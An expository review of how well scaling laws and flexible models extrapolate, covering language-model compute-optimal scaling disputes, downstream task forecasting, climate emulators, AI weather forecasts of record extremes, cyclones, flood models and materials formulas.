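Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as the amount of computation raised to the power 0.73. With a hundred times the computation, a developer following their advice would make the model 29 times as large but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5, so the same increase in computation would call for a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. They then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed larger models that had used a similar amount of computation, because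 those models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the 2020 study had erred by not adapting the learning rate to the length of each run. The learning rate controls how much training adjusts the weights, and developers usually reduce it gradually towards the end. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first approximated the 2020 setup, then changed one feature at a time and estimated a again on two collections of text.

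| Setup | a on RefinedWeb | a on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation of the 2020 setup | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also reducing the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, without reducing the learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

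The suspected cause had little effect. The largest drop came from counting the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each possible token. Leaving it out understates the computation by roughly 10% for larger models and 90% for smaller ones. The second problem was the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate is still rising. The 2020 study used the same long warm-up for every model, so small models needed extra text to get past it. The third was the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. It was so large that the best small models were adjusted only a few hundred times. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and corrected for it afterwards, which is why they recommended 0.73 although their uncorrected estimate was 0.88.

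All three problems distorted the results most at the small end of the range, which changed the slope of the fitted line. The quality of the fit did not reveal the error. On RefinedWeb, the line with the wrong slope had an R² of 0.999, slightly higher than the 0.997 of the line with the corrected slope. If the two lines agreed at the largest budget that Porian and colleagues tested, their recommended model sizes would differ about 30-fold at Chinchilla's budget, which is some 23,000 times as large.

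Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly through analysis and simulation. The 2020 study left out the embedding parameters, which represent the tokens of the vocabulary as lists of numbers. In Pearce and Song's formula, a model with n non-embedding parameters has about 47,500 · n^(1/3) embedding parameters. These make up about 3% of the total when n is 1.6 billion, half when n is 10 million, and over 99% when n is 790, close to the smallest size in the 2020 study. Pearce and Song assumed that the Chinchilla law was exactly right, simulated 20 models over this range, counted only the non-embedding parameters, and got an exponent close to 0.73. On logarithmic axes, leaving out the embedding parameters bends the power law's straight line into a curve, so a straight line fitted to part of that curve has the wrong slope.

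There may also be no single correct exponent. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) prove for a theoretical model that the best exponent changes with the budget when the data contain a mixture of power laws, even if the developer tunes every setting perfectly.

### The cost of poor tuning

Lourie and colleagues argue that tuning matters more than anything else for laws fitted to small models. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and the predictions became accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. Only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1%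 at 134 million.

In the same experiments, the way of counting parameters made little difference, while reducing the learning rate during training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%. This looks like the opposite of what Porian and colleagues found, but they were estimating how to split a compute budget, while Lourie and colleagues were predicting the loss itself. A choice that lowers the loss at every size can greatly affect predictions of the loss but barely affect the estimated split.

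Poor tuning can also make a prediction for a large network inaccurate. In Metz's *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, an image classifier's loss followed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes as the network's width grew by more than two orders of magnitude, but the line's prediction was far off for a network a little over ten times wider still. Metz had chosen the learning rate on small networks and kept it fixed. After training networks of 12 sizes at 12 learning rates each, Metz found that larger networks needed lower learning rates, and that a lower rate would have brought the large network close to the predicted loss.

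Metz suggests treating a scaling law as a prediction of the best achievable result, so that a run that falls short of it is a sign that something needs tuning. This is useful advice for engineers, but it makes the law hard to refute, because someone can blame almost any shortfall on settings nobody has tried.

### When size and data interact

The Chinchilla law also makes an assumption that better tuning can't fix. Its derivative with respect to model size is

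∂L/∂N = −α · A · N^(−α−1)

which doesn't contain D. Differentiating again with respect to D therefore gives exactly zero, whatever the constants are. The same is true of any law of the form f(N) + g(D) + E. In practical terms, the law assumes that doubling a model's size lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on a billion tokens or a trillion.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption at Meta. They estimated the second derivative directly from the losses of several hundred training runs and found that it was nonzero throughout and mostly negative, meaning that larger models gain more from extra data. They then added one constant, k, to the Chinchilla law:

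L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the Chinchilla law when k = 1, but the two terms interact when k is below 1. Suppose k is 0.5 and a larger model reduces the size term from 4 to 1. If data are scarce and the data term is 12, the loss above the floor falls from √16 to √13, a drop of 0.39. If data are unlimited and the data term is 0, it falls from √4 to √1, a drop of 1. The Chinchilla law would give a drop of 3 in both cases.

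Videau and colleagues compared the laws on two sets of training runs. One was Meta's own, with 134 combinations of model size and data. The other came from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, who had proposed a more elaborate law called Farseer. Farseer has nine constants, compared with five for Chinchilla and six for Skaling, and it lets the exponent for data vary with the size of the model:

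L = e^(a₃·N^γ + b₃) + e^(a₂·N^β + b₂) · D^(−e^(a₁·N^α + b₁))

Each law was fitted once to a full grid of model sizes and data amounts, and once to an L-shaped grid of only the smallest models and the shortest runs, which takes less compute. The table gives the average percentage error in the loss for held-out runs inside the grid and for runs far outside it, with larger models and more data than any in the fit.

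| Runs and law | Full grid, inside | Full grid, far outside | Cheap grid, inside | Cheap grid, far outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's runs: Chinchilla | 0.8% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 14.6% |
| Meta's runs: Farseer | 1.7% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Meta's runs: Skaling | **0.3%** | **0.7%** | **0.3%** | **1.2%** |
| Li and colleagues' runs: Chinchilla | 0.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| Li and colleagues' runs: Farseer | 1.7% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
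| Li and colleagues' runs: Skaling | **0.4%** | **2.3%** | **0.9%** | **1.5%** |

On Meta's full grid, the Chinchilla law had an R² of 0.992 on held-out runs inside the grid, but its error was more than six times as large on runs far outside it. The extra constant removed most of that increase. On a grid that took about a fifth of the computation, the Chinchilla law's error on runs far outside the grid rose to 14.6%, while Skaling's stayed close to 1%.

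This is good evidence that the additive form can be wrong, but weaker evidence that Skaling is right. The far test on Meta's runs contains only three models. The far test on the full grid of Li and colleagues' runs contains seven, and there the three laws were almost equally accurate. Skaling also gained little on the original Chinchilla measurements. The fitted k for those measurements was 0.77, much closer to 1 than the values of 0.31 to 0.45 in the table's four fits. Videau and colleagues think differences in how developers tuned the runs may explain part of this variation.

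Adding constants to a scaling law doesn't reliably improve its predictions. On the full grids, Farseer was less accurate than the Chinchilla law inside the grid, and its error was two to three times as large when only the amount of data went beyond the grid's range. Farseer did much better than the Chinchilla law on the low-compute grids, though its errors varied a lot between repeated fits. Li and colleagues reported an average extrapolation error of 0.50% for Farseer, compared with 2.68% for Chinchilla. Videau and colleagues couldn't reproduce this advantage on the full grid, even with the original fitting procedure. The two teams held out different runs, so their results aren't directly comparable, but each team found its own law to be the best.

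Interaction alone is not enough either. Kaplan's law also has it, but its exponents are tied together and it has no floor on the loss. Kricheli and colleagues fitted the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws to their runs at fixed ratios. On runs at other ratios, the average R² was 0.50 for Kaplan's law and 0.78 for Chinchilla's. Some of this difference arose because the fitting software occasionally left N_c and D_c at their starting values.

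The recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which law is used. For a budget ten times beyond the range of Li and colleagues' data, the Chinchilla law gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling gives between 20 and 40. On these data, Skaling's ratio falls as the budget grows, but Li and colleagues concluded from Farseer that the ratio should rise. On Meta's runs, Skaling's ratio also rises.

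A developer who already knows the ratio of tokens to parameters can avoid much of this problem by fitting a simple power law to runs with that ratio. Videau and colleagues grouped Li and colleagues' runs by ratio and predicted the results of the runs that used the most compute from those that used less. For ratios of 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, fitting a separate power law for each ratio gave an error of 0.8%, compared with 0.9% for Skaling and 3.5% for the Chinchilla law. However, the simple power law can't be used to find the best ratio.

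### A forecast made before training

Most tests of scaling laws use existing training runs, so researchers can adjust their methods after seeing the results. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, ran a more demanding test in particle physics, using networks that classify jets (sprays of particles from collisions) into 210 categories. They fitted the Chinchilla law to 136 small training runs, then trained five larger models and compared the measured losses with the predictions.

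| Parameters | Computation relative to the largest fitted run | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 times | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% |

Every prediction was within 1%, and the error didn't grow with the distance of extrapolation. The larger runs also used a different batch size and made almost three passes through the data, while the small runs never completed one, so the law held despite some changes in procedure.

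The task was easier than the percentages suggest, because the five losses are so similar that a constant guess of 0.77 would have been within about 2% every time. The law still did much better than a constant, with an R² of 0.92 calculated from the numbers in the table. The extrapolation in training data was also shorter than the factor of 113 suggests, since the large models were trained on 3 billion jets, only about three times as many as the longest runs in the fit.

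Although the predictions were accurate, some of the constants were very uncertain. The floor could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 without noticeably changing the fit. The law also implies that the best model for this dataset has at most 100,000 parameters, fewer than any model in the fit. Uslu and colleagues consider that number accurate to an order of magnitude at best. A law can therefore predict the loss well for models like those a laboratory plans to train, but still be an unreliable guide to which models the laboratory should train.

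### Findings that have lasted

There is a broader argument that results from small or early systems often still apply to larger or later ones, based on findings that survived big changes in how people build neural networks. In 2013, researchers discovered that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Networks still have this weakness, and the main partial remedy is still to train them on such altered images. From about 2016, researchers also found that networks pretrained on other data needed fewer examples to learn a new task. The logical extreme of this trend was a network that could learn from a handful of examples, as language models later did.

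There are similar cases in biology over a much wider range. Researchers who studied bacteria and the viruses that infect them discovered principles of gene regulation that also apply to humans. Some of their colleagues had expected to learn little about complex organisms from such simple systems.

According to this argument, trends can break and large models can gain abilities that small ones lack, but findings can outlast such changes if people work out which version of a finding is the general one and what might stop it from holding.

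This is a good reason to take small experiments seriously, but it supports qualitative findings better than numerical forecasts. The finding that pretraining reduces the need for examples can remain true while an exponent changes from 0.73 to 0.5, and a budget depends on the exponent. The examples are also ones that people remember because the findings lasted. Bacteria and humans share an ancestry, which helps explain why so much carried over, but a biologist who knew only bacteria might still be wrong about how humans reproduce.

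### From loss to task scores

Most people who use a model care about what it can do, which its loss measures only indirectly. In the particle-physics study, the loss fell by 3.5% between the smallest and largest of the five models, but accuracy at recognising jets from top quarks hardly changed, going from 94.31% to 94.33%. A stricter measure, the number of unwanted jets the model rejects for each one it lets through, improved from 616 to 651.

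A score can stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise quickly, even when the model's underlying accuracy improves smoothly. Suppose a task counts an answer as correct only if ten tokens in a row are right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The score is then p^10. It rises from 0.1% to 2.8% as p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, which is easy to miss in a small test, but from 35% to 60% as p goes from 0.9 to 0.95. A straight line fitted to the early scores would not predict the later jump.

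Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common such irregular patterns are in 46 tasks from an earlier study. That study had proposed that scores follow a straight line once the loss is suitably transformed. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) fitted such a line closely. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

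Experimental details can change the pattern. On a set of questions about conversations, the text used to measure the loss determined which of two training datasets seemed better. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer choices and different models. A test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend did appear in the study with a wider range. So the 39% figure partly reflects how researchers ran the experiments, and shouldn't be taken as the share of all tasks that are predictable.

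Comparing two designs is easier than predicting a model's score. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if they have the same loss. A developer can then choose the design that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing what abilities the model will have. This approach can't help with choosing the training data, because it only works when both designs are trained on the same data.

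### Power laws with a bend

One way to handle irregular curves is to add bends to the power law. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a form that joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend, or "break", it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the score or error and x is the quantity that grows, such as model size. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets its first slope. The break lies at x = d, c₁ is the change in slope there, and f sets how gradual the change is. Each additional break adds three more constants. Unlike a simple power law, this formula can describe a score that falls before it rises, or one that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

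Caballero and colleagues compared the broken neural scaling law with four simpler forms. It extrapolated most accurately on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. No other form was best on more than 14% of the image tasks or 10% of the language tasks.

But a break can't be predicted if it lies far beyond the data. The earlier example of a curve that a power law fails to predict, y = x/(1 + x/50), is exactly a broken power law with its break at x = 50. At x = 1, 2, 4 and 8, 1 + x/50 is still fairly close to 1, and four points can't determine six constants. More points in the same range would help only if they were precise enough to reveal the slight bend. A broken power law is therefore most useful when the measurements already reach the start of the change.

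### A network that predicts other networks

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network, NeuNeu, to predict how a language model's task scores will change during training, instead of using a fixed formula. NeuNeu has 19.5 million parameters and learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks.

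The main rival was a logistic law, an S-shaped curve fitted separately to each task:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(ℓ − L₀)))

Here ℓ is the model's average loss on a fixed text, b is the accuracy at very high loss, a is the height of the rise above b, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. On runs that neither method had trained on, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic law. NeuNeu also correctly predicted which of two models would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law.

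The test runs included two unfamiliar families of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and one of these families used a different kind of network. On these runs, the logistic law and the broken power law had errors about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. NeuNeu remained the most accurate method, and its lead grew. On the high-field tokamaks, by contrast, the flexible models failed and the power law still predicted well.

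Part of the explanation may be how NeuNeu receives its inputs. Hu and colleagues converted losses into probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1, and measured computation in steps relative to each run. These inputs serve much the same purpose as dimensionless variables. A model with 12 billion parameters is far larger than any in the training data, but its curve of accuracy against relative progress may look much like those of the smaller models.

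The comparison was not equal, however. NeuNeu received the accuracies from the first 20% of each test run and had to predict the rest. The logistic law received no accuracies from the test run, but it did get the model's true average loss at every later point, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Hu and colleagues describe this as a strict advantage for the logistic law. Knowing the loss is better than having to predict it, but it doesn't make up for the missing accuracies. If a new family of models scores five points higher than earlier models at every level of loss, because its training data suit the task better, the logistic law's predictions will be five points too low throughout, even with perfect knowledge of the loss. A version that could shift its curve to match the first 20% of the run would remove this error.

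Hu and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their network. One that used only the early accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic law. The other 10% came from the probabilities for individual tokens. Adding only the average loss to the accuracies didn't help, and it made predictions worse on eight of ten main benchmarks.

These results show that the detailed probabilities contain some useful information that the average leaves out. They don't show how much of the improvement came from flexibility, because the simplest network both replaced the logistic law's fixed curve with a learned one and added the early accuracies. Separating these effects would require a logistic law that could adjust to the same early accuracies. Another useful comparison would be a forecast that repeats the last observed accuracy, since some scores change little after the first fifth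 of a run.

Another method in the study, LC-PFN, is an existing network trained on artificial learning curves to predict learning curves in general. It received the same first 20% of accuracies as NeuNeu but performed only about as well as the logistic law overall. Flexibility and early accuracies alone therefore don't explain NeuNeu's advantage, and training on real language-model runs probably accounts for much of it. On the unfamiliar families, though, the logistic law's predictions got dramatically worse and LC-PFN's did not. This suggests that using accuracies from the beginning of a run makes a forecast less vulnerable to a change in the relation between loss and accuracy.

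NeuNeu needs early accuracies, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run that has used a fifth of its budget, but not whether to start one. That decision still depends on a law fitted to smaller models, or on a network that predicts results from a run's planned configuration.

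## Comparisons in the earth sciences and materials science

Developers of language models can check an extrapolation by training the larger model. Climate scientists and flood forecasters have to wait for the conditions they predict, so they build tests from existing data instead. Some of these tests include only conditions within the range of the training data.

### Two straight lines against 100 million parameters

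An Earth system model simulates the atmosphere, oceans and ice. Running one for a single pathway of future emissions can take weeks and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. People who need results for many pathways therefore use emulators, which are cheaper models fitted to its output.

Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, compared deep networks with linear pattern scaling, a method from around 1990. It consists of two straight-line fits:

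global warming = w · (cumulative CO₂ emissions) + b

local change = w_local · (global warming) + b_local

The second line has different constants for each map cell. If a cell warms 1.5 times as fast as the globe, two degrees of global warming mean about three degrees there. The same form applies to rainfall.

The comparison used ClimateBench, a public benchmark in which emulators learn from simulated history and three future pathways, then predict 2080 to 2100 under a fourth pathway. The strongest network on the benchmark was ClimaX, which has 108 million parameters, while linear pattern scaling has about 28,000 constants for the whole map. The table gives normalised errors for the predicted maps, where lower is better.

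| Variable | Linear pattern scaling | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature | **0.079** | 0.085 |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | **6.69** |
| Precipitation | **1.87** | 2.19 |
| Heavy precipitation | **2.25** | 2.68 |

The linear method was more accurate on three of the four maps. ClimaX was more accurate on the global averages of both precipitation measures, and each method did better on six of the benchmark's twelve scores.

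The temperature result isn't surprising, because warming is nearly proportional to cumulative emissions. The precipitation result is more surprising, because precipitation responds nonlinearly to emissions. Lütjens and colleagues attributed much of this result to natural variability. Two simulations with the same emissions but slightly different starting conditions drift apart, so one may have a wet decade while the other has a dry one, a difference that can't be predicted from the emissions. ClimateBench averages only three simulations per pathway, which leaves a lot of this variation in the data.

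Unlike a straight line, a neural network can bend to fit a wet decade. In a synthetic example with one input, the networks filtered out most of the rapid noise but fitted some of the slow fluctuations, which look much like a response to emissions. Standard precautions against overfitting did not stop the networks from fitting these fluctuations.

Lütjens and colleagues then used another climate model with 50 simulations per pathway. Averaging 50 simulations instead of 3 makes the random fluctuations about a quarter as large. They trained the linear method and a network of about 485,000 parameters on averages of different numbers of simulations, and scored both against the average of all 50. The linear method predicted precipitation better with three simulations, and the two methods did about equally well with six. With 50, the network's error was 0.0748 millimetres a day, compared with 0.0785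 for the linear method. The linear method predicted temperature better at every number of simulations, and with 50 its error was 0.099 °C, compared with 0.135 °C for the network.

The network's advantage on precipitation is weak evidence that it extrapolates better, because its error was only 5% lower and Lütjens and colleagues stopped its training when its error on the test pathway stopped improving. This gave the network some help from the test data that the linear method didn't get. The linear method's earlier advantage isn't robust either, because the network did better with at least one random choice of three simulations.

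Neither result really tests extrapolation, because the test pathway has middling emissions, with one training pathway below it and two above. The benchmark also has no pathway in which temperatures overshoot a target and then fall, a case where linear pattern scaling is known to perform poorly. Lütjens and colleagues suggest adding a pathway with lower emissions than any in training.

### Weather records

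Most weather comparisons test the network against a physical simulation, not an empirical law. The best-known is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. These equations hold at 45 °C as well as at 25 °C. An empirical law lacks this physical basis because its exponents are fitted to existing data. A simulation also contains some fitted constants, for instance for clouds too small to resolve, but most of its structure comes from physics. A win for HRES is therefore evidence that known physics extrapolates better than learned patterns, not that power laws do.

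Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with the networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every value for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

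The networks mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but HRES did better on the records at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). The networks underestimated temperatures during heat records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the previous record was exceeded. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft ceiling and conclude that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation.

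These tests may not go far beyond the training range. A temperature of 40 °C may be new for London, but the training data for a global network include many such days elsewhere. GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 also came from a version trained on data through 2019, so some of the records may have been within its training range even locally.

A further objection is that a network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 41 °C and a 90% chance of reaching 36 °C. The forecast that minimises the expected squared error is 36.5 °C. If the record falls, this forecast is 4.5 degrees too low, even though the forecaster knew the exact odds. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather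 prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) both argue on these grounds that Zhang and colleagues' results don't establish a failure to extrapolate.

They are right that underprediction on record days proves little, but averaging alone can't explain why HRES did better. In the example, a simulation that gives 41 °C one time in ten and 36 °C otherwise would also be 4.5 degrees too low on average on record days. Its mean squared error on those days would be 22.5, slightly worse than the average forecast's 20.25. To do better on record days, a simulation needs another advantage, such as better information about them, a tendency to predict too many records, or a favourable choice of reference data.

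The choice of reference data mattered for temperature. Zhang and colleagues had checked the main networks against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 using the same reference for both, the networks had smaller errors on heat and cold records against ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors against the operational analysis. HRES was more accurate on wind records with either reference, so the networks' weakness there seems more likely to be real.

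HRES also predicts heat records too often. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared it with three networks on records in 2022, using the same reference for all four models. The table combines forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Heat records missed | Predicted heat records that were false alarms | Predicted records ÷ actual records |
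|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally did better when Biegert and colleagues scored only the days on which a record fell, because that measure ignores false alarms. At longer lead times it did clearly worse on a measure that counts them. The second measure is also biased, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the two lie equally far on either side of the record. An agency that would rather issue a needless heat warning than miss a deadly day might reasonably prefer HRES.

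Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly similar information about records and differed mainly in how readily they predicted them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports a result more favourable to the networks. After each model's predictions were recalibrated, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, record type and lead time considered. But the recalibration used the test data, so this result shows the best the forecasts could achieve.

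### Forecasts with odds attached

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Newer networks produce these directly, as ECMWF's physical simulation has long done.

Wessel and colleagues compared two such networks with the physical ensemble on heat records set in 2022. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, Google's network. A standard statistical correction, which adjusts the average and spread of the physical ensemble with a short fitted formula, reduced the ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%. WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected ensemble's score for predicting whether a record would fall three days later by 24%, and the correction alone improved it by 14%. Adjusting the physical ensemble with a few fitted constants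 therefore provided a large part of the network's advantage.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against the physical one. Their score counts both misses and false alarms beyond the record.

| Records | Improvement two days ahead | Improvement ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |

Three of the four also did better on wind records. The fourth, a small version of a network called GenCast, was 29% worse than the physical ensemble in forecasts made two days ahead.

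In the heat results, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at two days came from cases in which no record was broken. Reducing false alarms is useful, but it isn't the same as predicting the records better. The networks' advantage seemed to grow for heat far beyond the old record, which the physical ensemble predicted eight times too often. However, only 28 cases in the test were that extreme, and some may have come from neighbouring cells in the same heatwave.

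The results again depended on the reference data. When scored against ECMWF's analysis, three of the four networks generally did worse than the physical ensemble at the threshold of a heat record, though most regained an advantage further beyond it. The fourth, WeatherNext 2, had been tuned on that analysis. Wessel and colleagues used the same analysis and found that the physical ensemble predicted heat records too rarely rather than too often.

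Still, both studies contradict the broad claim that AI weather models can't forecast beyond local temperature records. The evidence for wind is weaker and more mixed.

### Cyclones stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled the training range of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. They removed from its training data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

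The full and control versions forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. In the version trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When that version started from a cyclone that was already strong, it predicted weakening. It was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem to a forecaster.

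Pressures below 988 hectopascals were common in the training data outside the tropics, where large winter storms produce them, but these examples didn't help with tropical cyclones. Winter storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing moisture, and the two have different wind patterns.

Sun and colleagues also trained one version of the network without strong cyclones from the Western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic. For the ocean whose strong cyclones were left out, each version predicted much stronger cyclones than the version trained without strong cyclones from any ocean. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific cyclones, the forecasts were about as good as those of the version trained on all the data. The network could generalize from strong cyclones in one ocean to those in another, but not from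 weak cyclones to strong ones.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. GraphCast predicted it well even though it was unprecedented there, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from similar extremes in other regions.

Sun and colleagues also found that the forecasts did not satisfy a basic balance between pressure and wind within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre, even in the version trained on all the data. That version still forecast strong cyclones reasonably well, so the missing balance can't by itself explain why the other version failed.

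Newer networks forecast cyclones better, although the tests did not withhold strong cyclones from training. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, forecast positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. It still underestimated peak winds. The training data may be part of the reason, because ERA5 itself understates the strongest winds in cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as the usual data. Its intensity forecasts were better than those of specialised regional simulations, so the weak winds in earlier forecasts were evidently not an unavoidable result of using a network.

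### Floods and a ceiling in the network

Hydrologists predict a river's flow from the weather over its catchment, the area that drains into it. A conceptual model represents the catchment as a few connected tanks, which fill with rain and empty at rates fitted to past flows. It falls between a physical simulation and an empirical law because it tracks the amount of water but uses fitted constants. The main flexible alternative is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes the weather data day by day and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory.

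An early test favoured the LSTM. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained the network without extreme floods and then tested it on them. It remained relatively accurate compared with both a conceptual model and the US National Water Model, which represents the physical processes in more detail. An LSTM constrained to conserve water also compared well with these two models, but it was less accurate on extreme floods than the ordinary LSTM.

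Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) found a more basic limit in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. They trained an LSTM on data from 196 Swiss catchments and fed it increasingly extreme rainfall. The model could not predict a flow above 73 millimetres a day (the depth of water if the flow were spread over the catchment), although the largest flow in its training data was 183 millimetres a day.

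The ceiling comes from a tanh curve, which keeps each number in the memory's output between −1 and 1. The prediction is usually a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. With three such numbers, weights of 20, 30 and 15, and a constant of 8, the prediction could not exceed 73, however much rain fell. Training could raise the weights, but very large floods are too rare to affect the average error much.

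In practice, the predictions levelled off before the memory reached its limits. Baste and colleagues found that the network's gates, which control what enters the memory, blocked much of the new rainfall input, so the predicted share of rain reaching the river fell as the rain got heavier. Hydrologists would expect that share to rise once the ground is saturated. A hybrid of the network and a conceptual model didn't have this problem. A larger network or more varied training data raised the level at which predictions flattened but didn't guarantee good extrapolation.

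These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the two tests differ in how far they extrapolate. Frame and colleagues compared predictions with real floods, but they defined an extreme flood by how rarely a river produces one. A flood that is extreme for a river in a dry region may be smaller than an ordinary flood in a wet one, so the training data for a network covering many rivers could have included flows of that size. The rainfall in the Swiss experiment went much further beyond the training range. Nobody has measured what those rivers would do under such rain, so Baste and colleagues had to judge the predictions by what is known about how catchments work.

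### Materials and molecules

The comparison by Muckley and colleagues is closer to a contest between formulas and flexible models. Their linear models had the form

y = a + b · (x₁^p · x₂^q · …)

which is a power law with a constant added. To find the product in brackets, they generated 500,000 random combinations of two to five inputs, each raised to some power or replaced by its logarithm, and kept the one that correlated best with the outcome in a separate validation set. They then fitted a and b to the training data.

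When extrapolating, these formulas had an average error only 5% above that of random forests and neural networks. They were more accurate on about 40% of the extrapolation tasks, so the flexible models did better on most of them.

The nine datasets covered subjects including melting points, concrete strength, aircraft wing noise and fish weight. A product of powers suits some of these very well. For example, a fish's weight is roughly proportional to its length times its height times its width, and this should hold for fish larger than any in the data.

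Muckley and colleagues created the extrapolation tasks by sorting each dataset into clusters of similar cases and holding out whole clusters. A held-out cluster can lie between two training clusters, so some of the tasks may have been closer to interpolation. The comparison also gave the formulas some help, because the validation set consisted of other held-out clusters and the search could favour a product that worked on unfamiliar cases. The forests and networks ran with default settings, which Muckley and colleagues chose because tuning for interpolation can make extrapolation worse. Tuning these models on unfamiliar clusters would have been a stricter test of the formulas.

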